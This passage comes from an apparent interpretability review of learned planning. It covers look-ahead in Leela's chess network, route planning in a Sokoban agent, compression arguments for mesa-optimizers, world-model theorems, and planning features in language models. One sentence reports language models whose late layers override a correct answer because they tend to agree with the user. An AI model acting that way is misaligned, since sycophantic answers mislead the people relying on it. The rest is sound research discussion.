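Of the additional look-ahead heads Cruz identified, L12H17 and L13H3 behaved much like L12H12, while two heads in layer 11 had no visible effect.

These experiments show that look-ahead is present, but not that it produced the earlier solution. For that, the researchers read the policy after layer 13, using 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was on top at that point. They then removed attention weights and checked whether the correct move lost its lead:

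| Weights removed | Correct move loses its lead |
|---|---|
| L12H12, third move to first | 29.9% |
| All other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| L12H12 and L13H3, third move to first | 44.4% |
| Strongest other weight in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

In many of these puzzles, then, the earlier solution depended on look-ahead. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the same information can reach the first move's square by other paths. The correct move still kept its lead in more than half the puzzles after the researchers cut both links. Some of those solutions may have depended on other look-ahead heads, and others on heuristics that happened to favour the right move.

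Before the first move, the value head gives an average winning chance of only 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. After the correct move is played, its estimate for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. The network evidently detects many of these wins only after the decisive move has been played.

The value head's first estimate can be low partly because Leela is unlikely to play the winning move. The value head learns from the results of games that Leela played, so it should predict the winning chance under Leela's own choice of moves. On average, the policy gives the solution a 16.9% probability, and the estimated winning chance after the solution is 75.7%, so the solution contributes 0.169 × 75.7, or 12.8 percentage points, to the expected winning chance. Adding the contributions of all the other legal moves gives 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate.

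### Weakening the preference for safe moves

The researchers suspected that a general preference for safety overrides the solution. To measure such preferences, they used the formulas that Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, applies to features such as king safety and threats. For a feature c, the preference of a policy π is

Σ π(m) × (c after move m − c now),

where the sum runs over all legal moves m. Suppose a policy gives 75% to a move that improves the score for the opponent's threats by 0.4 pawns, and 25% to a move that worsens it by 0.8. Its preference is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1 pawns, a slight tendency to reduce the opponent's threats.

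They calculated this for every layer on 10,000 positions from engine games. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers weakened the preference directly. They calculated which direction of change in the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and averaged it over the same kind of engine games. They then moved the activations at every square the opposite way:

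h′ = h − 0.5 × n × v,

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and n is the average length of the activations at that layer. This is a large change, half the typical size of the activations themselves.

The intervention worked best after layer 13, just before the override. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the strength of the change on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other. With the strength fixed at 0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the large collection of forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose it. Intervening in random directions helped much less.

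The result supports the safety explanation, but a network that favors riskier moves has an advantage on puzzles, because every puzzle contains a winning move and that move is often a sacrifice or an attack. In ordinary games many sacrifices are mistakes, so the same change could make Leela play worse. With the intervention, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had ranked the correct move first. The intervention must therefore do more than recover solutions that the final layer has suppressed.

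The researchers also examined whether the change merely makes the network choose more captures and checks. Across 31 features from Stockfish, those more closely tied to particular types of move tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety features recovered clearly more than this relationship predicts, with the opponent's threats furthest above the prediction. The fourth, the player's own king safety, recovered only slightly more than predicted.

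A change after layer 2, much earlier in the network, provides more specific evidence of an override. It strengthened Leela's preference for exposing the opponent's king and raised the share of puzzles solved to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the correct move's probability changed little through the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the final layer. The early change therefore worked mainly by making the final layer less likely to reject the correct move, rather than by helping the network find it.

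### The search that Leela learned from

Since Leela's policy learns to match a search program's move counts, the final layer might be reproducing a bias in the search. The researchers tested this by running the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its weight to the correct move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, they would have strongly pushed the network toward the solution.

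The final layer's effect on the training loss depends on the kind of puzzle. The table gives the average cross-entropy between the policy and the search result, with lower numbers meaning a better match:

| Policy read after | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Final layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |

Over the two sets combined, the final layer lowers the average loss from about 1.21 to 0.98, so training can favour it even though it spoils some solutions. Sandmann and colleagues describe the override as a failure of the network rather than of its training objective. This is right for each puzzle taken separately, since the search would have given the correct move as the target. But training minimises the average loss over many positions, so a preference for caution can survive if it helps in most of them.

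With search switched on, Leela recovers nearly all the forgotten puzzles. The researchers gave the engine different search budgets and also tried a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13. A node is one position in the search tree:

| Search budget in nodes | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
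| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

Search helps because it eventually tries the neglected move, though the move's low probability delays this, and the value head can then evaluate the resulting position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates this position higher than the one after Leela's preferred move. The table also makes it unlikely that the logit lens badly misrepresents layer 13, because the engine found solutions sooner with that layer's policy.

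### Look-ahead as one influence among several

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned algorithm inside a network need not determine what the network does. The forgotten puzzles show this for at least some positions in one chess network. Leela looked ahead to the checkmate in these positions but did not play it, so anyone who predicted its move from the look-ahead mechanism would have been wrong, and its answer alone would not have revealed the look-ahead.

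The safety explanation is less certain. The researchers ran their causal experiments on a single network, and they do not know what mechanism makes it favor cautious moves. Their measures of safety come from formulas that people wrote for another engine, and score only the position immediately after a move. Leela may represent danger differently. For instance, the final layer could have learned that quiet moves are usually right, without estimating how safe each one is.

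Related work describes language models in which late layers override a correct answer that could be read from earlier layers, either because the prompt contains false examples or because the model tends to agree with the user. This suggests that such overrides are not limited to chess, although the causes may have little in common.

Once a search program has found a forced checkmate, it does not need to weigh it against the safety of its own king. Leela's policy network is closer to adding up evidence. A promising future move raises the score of the present one, but other considerations, such as king safety, can outweigh it. The same kind of conflict led BT4, the newer Leela network, to miss an immediate checkmate.

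## What the cases share and where they differ

The four main cases differ in how the networks learned, how they compute and how closely researchers have examined them. "Untested" means the researchers did not run that test.

| | Two-step agents | Sokoban DRC | Go network (Leela Zero) | Chess network (Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Reward | Reward | Moves preferred by tree search | Tree-search move counts and game results |
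| Search supplied the targets | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrence | Yes | Yes, with several ticks per move | No | No |
| Represented future moves | Untested | Yes, for boxes and agent | None found for ladders | Yes, in selected puzzles |
| Learned transitions | A stored rule fits better | Yes, for single pushes | Untested | Partly; the input lists piece moves |
| Evaluation of alternatives | None found | Yes, but crude | Untested | Parallel scores for candidate moves |
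| Measured horizon | None | About 50 moves | None | Fifth move; seventh only weakly |
| Benefit from extra computation | Untested | About 5 percentage points on medium levels | Untested (single pass) | Untested (single pass) |
| Causal evidence | None for planning | Strong | Moderate, for a breaker detector | Strong, for look-ahead in selected puzzles |

The horizons are not directly comparable, because the chess figures count both players' moves. The Sokoban figure comes from *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the path-channel study. Even 50 steps ahead, the path channels ranked squares with a coming move above other squares more than 95% of the time. The network handles each box separately, and its links fade after 10 to 15 squares, so a long plan consists of several shorter routes rather than a single 50-square route.

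### Plans, look-ahead and search

On current evidence, the two-step agents do not plan or look ahead, since a stored rule explains their choices better.

The study of the Go network also does not demonstrate look-ahead, because the network's ladder detector responds to a stone already on the board. The parts of the network that the study did not explain may still use look-ahead.

Leela's chess network looks ahead, at least in the puzzles researchers selected. Whether it has a plan depends on the definition. It represents some of its own later moves while choosing the current one, which is a plan in the loose sense of a represented sequence of actions. The 2024 Sokoban study uses a stricter test, which requires that changing the network's state also changes its later actions to match. Nobody has edited a future move inside Leela and checked whether the network goes on to play it. Such a test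 would make little sense for Leela, because the network computes each move from scratch and the edit would not carry over.

The Sokoban DRC passes the stricter test, because editing its stored routes often changes where it goes. It also comes closest to search, because its stored routes compete. Leela scores several candidate moves in parallel, but the evidence that it compares the continuations that follow them is much weaker.

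Two less-studied kinds of network resemble the DRC. The Sokoban ResNet forms readable routes in a single pass and changes course when researchers edit them. The maze networks from neuroscience also represented routes that stimulation could change, but they learned by copying optimal moves, so they provide little evidence about training from reward.

### Future moves on their own squares

In both Sokoban and chess, the network stores information about a later move at a square involved in that move. Much of this comes from the architecture, since both networks keep separate activations for each square. In chess, Cruz confirmed that the square where a later move ends is the important one, while the square where it starts has almost no direct effect.

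The neuroscience maze networks learned such a map through training, without a built-in grid. But every Sokoban network with good evidence of a plan has a grid. Guez and colleagues also trained an LSTM without one but did not look inside it. Probing that network would help show whether the grid makes planning possible or just makes plans easier to find.

The task seems to affect how far ahead the network represents its moves. The paths decoded from the Mini PacMan agent were much shorter than the routes in Sokoban, although the architecture and training method were the same.

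Both networks also revise their choices as they compute. The DRC's decoded routes become steadily more accurate, while Leela's preferred move can change abruptly from one layer to the next. Sandmann and colleagues give an example in which the right first move is a knight sacrifice that forces checkmate. The network first favours queen moves, then greedy captures, then checks, and at layer 12 a quiet rook move. All the earlier choices they show would lose, and the sacrifice ranks first only in the final output. This looks more like a series of increasingly sophisticated heuristics than the gradual improvement of a single plan.

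Heuristics influence the DRC as well. It prefers straight routes, and some of its unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues call these channels "heuristics" but do not know what they compute. They also found that routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, provided the box and target are within 10 to 15 squares of each other. Something in the network must therefore guide a route's growth before its ends meet.

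### Conditions for planning

Several features of the tasks and networks could encourage planning, but few experiments have varied one feature while holding the others fixed:

| Condition | Plans or look-ahead with it | Plans or look-ahead without it | Controlled test of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied levels or rewards | Sokoban, chess, mazes with changing rewards | Not reliably in mazes with a fixed goal | Yes, in networks trained by imitation |
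| Irreversible errors | Sokoban, chess | Mazes | None |
| Recurrence over a grid | Sokoban DRC | Sokoban ResNet, chess | Partial |
| Large network | Chess | Single-layer DRC | Partial |
| Targets from search | Chess | Sokoban | None |

The maze experiment is the clearest test because it compared networks trained with changing rewards to similar networks trained with a fixed goal. Its result supports the idea that variety makes stored responses less useful and plans more useful. The closest Sokoban experiment compared success rates after training on only 10,000 levels, but nobody checked whether those agents had weaker internal plans.

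In their appendix, Bush and colleagues compare a DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times per move, with a DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each per move. Both networks perform nine layer updates per move and trained for 100 million steps, but the DRC(9,1) has many more weights because its layers don't share them.

| | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|
| New levels solved | 84.9% | 94.2% |
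| Additional medium levels solved after five thinking steps | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Readable routes | Yes | Yes, in the later layers |
| Edits change behaviour | Yes | Yes, depending on the layer |

Even a single repeated layer can therefore support a plan. The larger network solves more levels and gains much more from thinking time, but the researchers do not report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of this is luck.

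The small network also separates two signs of planning that usually appear together. Its decoded routes become more accurate during the thinking steps, and edits to its own route are very successful, yet the extra time hardly helps it solve more levels. Someone who tested only its behaviour might conclude that it does not plan. Perhaps its routes improve mostly on levels it would have solved anyway, or perhaps it cannot resolve the conflicts between boxes that make medium levels hard.

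Irreversible errors are a plausible reason for an agent to look ahead, but no one has tested this by training a DRC on a version of Sokoban in which the agent can also pull boxes. Planning also appeared in the mazes, where a wrong step reduces reward but doesn't make the rest of the route impossible. Irreversibility may make planning more likely to emerge, but it does not seem necessary.

Training on the output of a search program is not necessary either, because the DRC learned from reward alone. It is also unclear how much such training helps. The Go and chess networks both learned from tree search, and researchers have found look-ahead only in the chess network, but the two also differ in game, architecture and the kind of position examined. A fair test would be to train the same transformer once on search results and once on reward, then repeat the patching experiments on both. The network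 trained on reward would probably need far more games to reach similar strength.

A theoretical paper, *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), suggests another condition. It treats thinking as an action that changes the agent's internal state but not the environment. Such an action brings no immediate reward, so training favours it only if the changed state leads to better choices later. This requires the initial policy to already contain useful sub-policies that thinking can trigger.

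This theory may help explain the pacing in Sokoban. Walking in a circle helps only once the recurrent layers can use the extra ticks to improve a route. But the DRC started from random weights, so it had to learn both the computation that benefits from extra time and the habit of pacing to gain it. The theory may apply more directly to language models, which start reinforcement learning with many abilities from earlier training.

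### Agents outside board games

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a recurrent agent in ForageWorld, a survival game they built. The agent explores an arena of 96 × 96 squares but sees only 9 × 11 squares at a time. It has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. At each step it receives the reward

R = 0.1 × (1 + Σ sign(level − 5)),

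where the sum covers health, food, water and energy. If all four levels are above 5, the agent earns 0.5. If two are above and two below, it earns 0.1. The formula gives no direct credit for knowing where things are.

The agent first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by direct routes. It preferred patches where it had seen more cows and met fewer predators. A linear decoder reading the network's 512 recurrent units could predict the agent's position relative to its starting point as far as 50 to 100 steps ahead, which the researchers interpret as evidence of long-range planning.

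The decoding result depended on also training the network to report its current position. When the researchers removed this extra objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agent performed worse in large arenas. Reward alone evidently did not produce a position code that the decoder could read. This counts against the stronger claim that model-free training was enough, even though the extra objective concerned only the present position.

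A decoder might also predict future positions without finding a plan. The baseline was the average distance the agent moves in the given time, so a decoder could beat it by using the agent's position near the edge to predict a drift back towards the middle. The researchers did not edit the decoded positions to see whether the agent would go somewhere else. The agent's behaviour is good evidence of memory, but the study does not establish that it plans or looks ahead in the sense used for Sokoban and chess.

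Other work on model-free agents has found some of the components a planner would need. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites earlier evidence that navigation agents develop internal maps. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) makes a similar case for the critic. The researchers slightly changed what the agent observed and recorded how the critic's estimate shifted. After long training, the critic distinguished a diamond the agent could collect from one that was only present. Collecting a diamond usually requires a tool such as a pickaxe.

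The critic must therefore have learned something about which events lead to others. But its estimate of future reward can reflect this without representing the steps that would obtain the diamond. Similarly, an agent with a map of the walls can still choose its next move by habit.

Research on language models also shows why probe results need to be checked with edits. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined how models complete rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, probes could read the coming rhyme in all three model families, and more easily in larger models. But patching the activations at that point had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to rely on the rhyme word in the first line. If the ForageWorld agent resembles those models, its future positions could be readable without guiding its actions.

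### Why researchers chose these games

Plans are unusually easy to describe in board games, since a Sokoban plan assigns directions to squares and a chess plan is a series of moves between squares. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people already know how to program a chess engine, so the researchers knew what kind of reasoning to look for. They acknowledge that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, and they chose puzzles that made look-ahead even easier to find.

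Bush and colleagues think their method could work for other agents, but the researcher must first guess what the agent plans with. For an agent playing the video game Breakout, they suggest looking for the bricks it intends to remove with its next ten hits. They expect local probes to work less well for simulated robots controlled by networks without a spatial layout. In such an agent, a failed probe might mean there is no plan, or that the researcher looked for the wrong thing.

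An experiment with AI systems shows how much this first guess matters. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave several systems a trained Sokoban agent, but no web access, and asked whether the agent formed plans. They then counted how many of the original study's 11 main findings each system recovered. Chung had also worked on that study. Du and Chung's own system, Station, in which several AI agents choose research directions and share results, recovered 8.33 findings on average. The others recovered between about 0.7 and 2.1.

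Early on, the less successful systems often chose unsuitable features to probe, which hampered their later work. Station found suitable features but missed that routes grow from both ends. The original paper had been public since 2025, so the underlying language models may have seen it in training, which would make rediscovery easier. Even so, most systems overlooked nearly all the evidence of a plan in a network where other researchers had already found one. A similar failure to find a plan in a less familiar agent would therefore be only weak evidence that the agent does not plan.

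## Does compression favour a planner that is reused?

Every network described so far learned a single game or a narrow type of task. Some researchers expect training to produce a planner that one network reuses for many goals and tasks. Their main reason is compression, since a short planning procedure could replace a long list of stored responses.

### The argument from short programs

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which introduced the term mesa-optimizer. They assume that training tends to favour simple policies, other things being equal. In their example, a program has to output a path through one long maze. A list of every turn grows with the maze, but a program that searches for a path stays the same length. If training selected the shortest successful program, it might produce one that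 solves every maze, even though it was trained on only one.

The example depends on the program receiving the maze as input. If it also had to store the layout, it would save nothing, because the layout and the search program together describe the route, so they can't be shorter than the route's shortest description. The argument works best where the details of a situation are visible and vary a lot but the method for handling them stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues give Go and chess as examples.

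In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) develops the argument further. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan to achieve it. It does not have to list complete plans and discard the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first look for a free hour in the calendar, then pick a shop near where they will be then.

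Wentworth expects reuse mainly because search breaks problems into smaller ones. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. A planner that accepts new goals is therefore useful even to a system with only one final goal. He also argues that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps with most road trips, whatever the destination.

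Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of the 2019 paper, has asked more broadly whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggests that this architecture might consist of a world model, a goal and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. An enormous table of stored responses could produce the same behaviour without any of these. But something had to fill in the table, so in a longer version of his conjecture the agent-like architecture can be in the program's history. The chess transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues would satisfy this version even if it never looked ahead, because it learned from answers that Stockfish had found by searching. The compression argument has a stronger conclusion, that a planner ends up inside the network.

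### Counting the bits

Suppose a network has a world model of W bits and has to handle n tasks. It could store a separate policy of h bits for each task, or it could have one planner of S bits and use g bits per task to specify the goal. The two totals are

separate policies: W + nh

one planner: W + S + ng

The world model cancels out, so the planner is shorter when

S < n(h − g).

With S = 50, h = 12 and g = 2, the planner saves ten bits per task and needs more than five tasks to recover its own cost:

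| Tasks | Separate policies (bits, excluding W) | One planner (bits, excluding W) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 52 |
| 3 | 36 | 56 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 72 | 62 |
| 20 | 240 | 90 |

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the separate policies share common parts, each new one might add only 5 bits instead of 12. The planner then saves 3 bits per task and gives a shorter total description only from the 17th task. The same happens if the planner needs task-specific heuristics that raise g from 2 to 9. If those heuristics take as many bits as a stored policy, the planner never gives a shorter description.

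The calculation also assumes that the stored policies need the world model. They may work without one, in which case the model's length counts only towards the planner's total. With W = 200, the planner then becomes the shorter option only after 25 tasks. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies in the earlier sections measured their equivalents in a trained network.

### What training selects for

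Gradient training does not minimise this total. The actor-critic rule, for example, has no term that counts bits. Any preference for short programs must come from elsewhere, such as the architecture, a penalty on large weights or the way training moves through the space of possible networks.

Wentworth relies on the last of these. A policy that needs few parameters leaves the others free to vary, so it fills more of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. Suppose a policy works only if each parameter it needs lies within a particular 1% of its range. A policy that needs 50 parameters then fills 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space and one that needs 60 fills 10⁻¹²⁰, so a random draw is 10²⁰ times as likely to hit the first. But training starts at one point and follows the gradient instead of drawing networks at random.

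In the comments on Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov objected that common training methods favour a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) rather than a short description. The two can conflict. A single weight of 10 adds 100 to the sum of squares, while 25 different weights between −1 and 1 add at most 25. A penalty on the norm is therefore smaller for the 25 weights, although they may take far more bits to write down.

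Vendrov also argued that if large networks contained such compact policies, a model like GPT-3 should be shrinkable to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but he thought that in practice performance fell sharply after a reduction of about half. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that a network with half its directions free to vary would already fill a very large region. He had some mathematics suggesting that networks in wide regions have fewer independent features, which would make them simple in a related sense. The link between training and description length is therefore plausible but imprecise, and the planner's ten-bit advantage at six tasks in the table above would be too small to rely on.

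Training improves a network in small steps, so a planner that is useless until every part works may never develop, even if it would be compact. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem themselves. The Sokoban network may have avoided it because its planner can develop gradually. A kernel that extends a route by one square could help with short pushes before the network can handle long ones.

They also offer a toy model of why varied environments should favour internal search. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend and the environment has N versions, each requiring a completely different policy. Building an internal optimiser that contributes x bits in every version costs f(x), and training divides the remaining bits among the versions. Each version then receives

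(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x². With two versions, the best choice is x = 1, which gives 50.5 bits per version, hardly more than the 50 available without an internal optimiser. With 20 versions, the best choice is x = 10, which uses the whole training budget and gives each version 10 bits instead of 5.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that every version needs a completely different policy. Sokoban levels share many local patterns, so training on hundreds of thousands of them may put much less pressure on a network to search than their number suggests.

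### The cost of running a planner

A short program can take a long time to run, so penalizing description length can have a different effect from penalizing running time. Hubinger and colleagues expected the first penalty to favour mesa-optimizers and the second to disfavour them, because a time penalty favours useful heuristics worked out in advance, during training. The Sokoban agent faced a time penalty, since every step it spent thinking reduced its reward. In a network that makes one pass per decision, using more layers for planning doesn't add to the running time, but it leaves fewer layers for other computation.

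In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization*, Beren Millidge (the "beren" of the first section) centres his argument on how much compute a system needs when it runs. An amortised policy takes a lot of compute to train but little to use, so it is worth training when a system has to make many similar decisions. Planning takes especially large amounts of compute when there are many possible actions or when the planner has only partial information about the situation. He therefore expects advanced systems to be hybrids that rely mostly on amortised responses and plan when a problem is new or important, much as people do.

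Such a hybrid might plan over several passes through the network rather than within a single one. Millidge points out that a language model can write down an intermediate result and read it in later passes, which gives it the repeated computation that search normally requires. A general planner could then exist in the written reasoning even if the network's internal planning remained specialised.

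Chess offers some evidence on the trade-off. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. The transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues has since reached grandmaster level without a search program, and the studies of Leela found look-ahead along some lines but no tree search. These networks learned from the output of search programs, so much of the heavy computation was done before they made a move, which is the kind of saving Millidge's account predicts.

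### What a general agent has to know

A network that handles many goals might share only a world model between them. It could learn once that a pushed box moves one square, then use this knowledge in separate heuristics for each goal. It would gain much of the benefit of compression without a shared planner.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this shared knowledge. The theorem applies to an agent that receives a goal and the history so far, and always responds to the same input with the same action. The environment must have a finite number of states and unchanging rules, the agent must be able to observe it fully, and every state must be reachable from every other. A goal can require up to n subgoals in order, or offer a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least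 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

Under these conditions, anyone who can question the agent about different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 when n = 10 and 0.06 when n = 100. The estimate gets better as the agent handles longer goals.

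The method relies on either-or goals. For example, suppose a lever opens a door 80% of the time. The agent can start with action a and succeed if the door opens at most k times in ten pulls, or start with action b and succeed if it opens more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 7 and switches to "at most k" at k = 8, which shows that the lever works about eight times in ten.

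The proof requires good performance only on a small set of such goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the method also recovered the transition probabilities fairly accurately from agents that failed some goals completely. Long-term goals do matter to the result, because Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

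The theorem does not show that the agent plans. The researchers state that it shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not how the agent uses it. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions, and someone could extract the same probabilities from it. The theorem also leaves open whether the information sits in one part of the network or is spread over many separate responses. In the earlier calculation, the theorem supports counting something like W for a sufficiently general agent, but it gives no information about S.

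*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later proves a similar result for agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe their environment, provided δ is below one half. It shows the gap between knowledge and planning more clearly, because for the goals in this proof an agent needs to know which alternative is more likely but does not need to find a route. After making the right first choice, the agent can move at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the required states. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking longer might change the result.

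Neither theorem applies directly to the Sokoban network, which receives no separate description of its goal. Researchers examined the network's weights to find its knowledge of box movements, and edited its routes to find its planning. A test for a reusable planner would need both kinds of evidence across several tasks.

### Levels of reuse

A procedure can be general in one respect and specialised in another. In Sokoban, the evidence gets weaker as the required kind of reuse becomes broader:

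| What changes | Does the network reuse its planning procedure? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Yes | Built into the convolutional layers |
| Box | Yes, with each box handled separately | Mostly follows from reuse across squares |
| Layout | Yes, within limits | New levels and some larger boards |
| Target positions | Yes | Targets move from level to level |
| Kind of goal | Untested | The goal was always to put boxes on targets |
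| Rules | Untested | The rules never changed |
| Game | Untested | Each agent learned one game |

The designers imposed reuse across squares by using convolutions. A 3 × 3 convolution that connects 32 channels to another 32 has 9,216 weights, which the network applies at every square. Separate weights for every square of a 10 × 10 board would require 921,600. Because this hundredfold reduction was built in before training began, the network's use of the same kernels everywhere is not evidence that training favours compression.

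Reuse across boxes is also partly to be expected. A box can stand on any square, so a kernel that extends a route for one box will usually do the same for another. The network still had to learn to keep the routes from interfering with each other. Its success with up to seven boxes, after training with four, suggests that this ability generalises to more boxes.

Layouts and target positions provide better evidence. A convolutional network could have learned only local heuristics, but the Sokoban network connects boxes to targets in new arrangements. In a narrow sense, it is already a planner that accepts different goals, because the targets in the picture specify where the boxes should go. The neuroscience maze networks went somewhat further. They were given a reward for every square and could find good routes under new rewards, but their task was always to collect as much reward as possible.

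No experiment tested whether the Sokoban network could use its routes for another kind of goal, such as clearing boxes out of a corridor. No experiment tested it with boxes that slide until they hit something, either. Bush and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture on Mini PacMan, and its decoded plans took a different form. That network had its own weights, so the result can't show that one planner serves two games.

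### Replacing the goal

If a network had a reusable planner, someone might be able to give it a new goal without retraining it. Wentworth has proposed aligning AI systems this way and calls the idea "retarget the search". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* lists the steps: find the system's internal concept of what we want, find its search process, and connect the search to that concept. It warns that the relevant concepts may be fuzzy, and the plan requires reliable tools for finding them.

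The Sokoban network allows part of this. Its planner starts routes at squares that certain channels mark as targets, so strengthening those signals at an empty square might make the network send a box there. A negative signal, like the one a wall produces, might make it avoid a square. Taufeeque and colleagues note that adding or subtracting activity along a path is a natural way for heuristics to influence the plan. Their experiments redirected moves and altered individual routes but did not give the network a new target in this way.

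A different kind of goal, such as preferring the longest route to each target, would be much harder to insert. The network's plans, preferences and knowledge of how boxes move share the same channels and kernels, so changing the preference would probably mean changing weights that also encode the rules of the game.

Retargeting may still be possible when channels are shared, because two kinds of information can occupy the same channels and remain separable, for example if they correspond to different patterns of activity. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that researchers could find and correct the goals of language-model agents if those agents search internally. Their Sokoban results are stronger evidence that researchers could find such a search process than that they could change its goal.

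Another difficulty is that heuristics can be specialised for one goal. A chess engine's search could in principle pursue any goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. But its evaluation function and tables of solved endgames are about winning, so most of what makes it strong would be of little use for that goal. Wentworth would reply that many heuristics are about the environment and would still be useful if the goal changed. This is probably true of some heuristics in the Sokoban network, including its tendency to extend routes in straight lines. Leela's bias towards cautious moves seems more closely tied to winning.

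### Planning in language models

Broadly trained language models are a better place to look for reuse, since one network handles many tasks. The best-known case is Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a next line ending in "rabbit", and a feature for "rabbit" was active in advance. When the researchers changed this feature, the model chose another final word and adjusted the words before it to fit. This is good causal evidence of planning, but it concerns only one type of task.

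*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, looks for planning in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, across several tasks. Its definition of planning has two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it.

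In the simplest task, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and features for words such as "accountant" were active before it did so. Turning these features off made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely.

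The same models completed couplets differently. They usually began the second line without much preparation. Near its end, they retrieved the sound they needed from the first line. Suppressing the original rhyme and strengthening another led the larger models to produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, so the models showed forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

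The researchers conclude that the models have piecemeal planning abilities and no unified mechanism. They did find a recurring pattern in which features for a future word activate other features that prepare for it. However, the features for "accountant" seem to represent the word in general, not only when the model is planning to use it. We would expect this if the tasks shared knowledge about words but each used it in its own way.

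Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could put more pressure on a language model to plan than ordinary pretraining does, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. During pretraining, it receives the correct earlier words even if it would have chosen badly. They did not test this suggestion, but it would be a natural way to connect the language results with the Sokoban ones.

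*What's the plan?* (2026) covers a wider range of models, 23 with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. It tests rhyming on 1,050 opening lines and question answering on 500 questions, where the model again has to choose between "a" and "an" before a noun. In both tasks, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between two intended outcomes and added it at a chosen point. This changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

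For rhymes, this result is more positive than Hanna and Ameisen's, perhaps partly because the studies tested backward planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen also saw the earlier words change, but then checked whether the new words made the new rhyme more likely. The success of one editing method in two tasks does not show that the model uses one planner for both, because adding "accountant" in one place and a rhyme in another could influence two separate processes.

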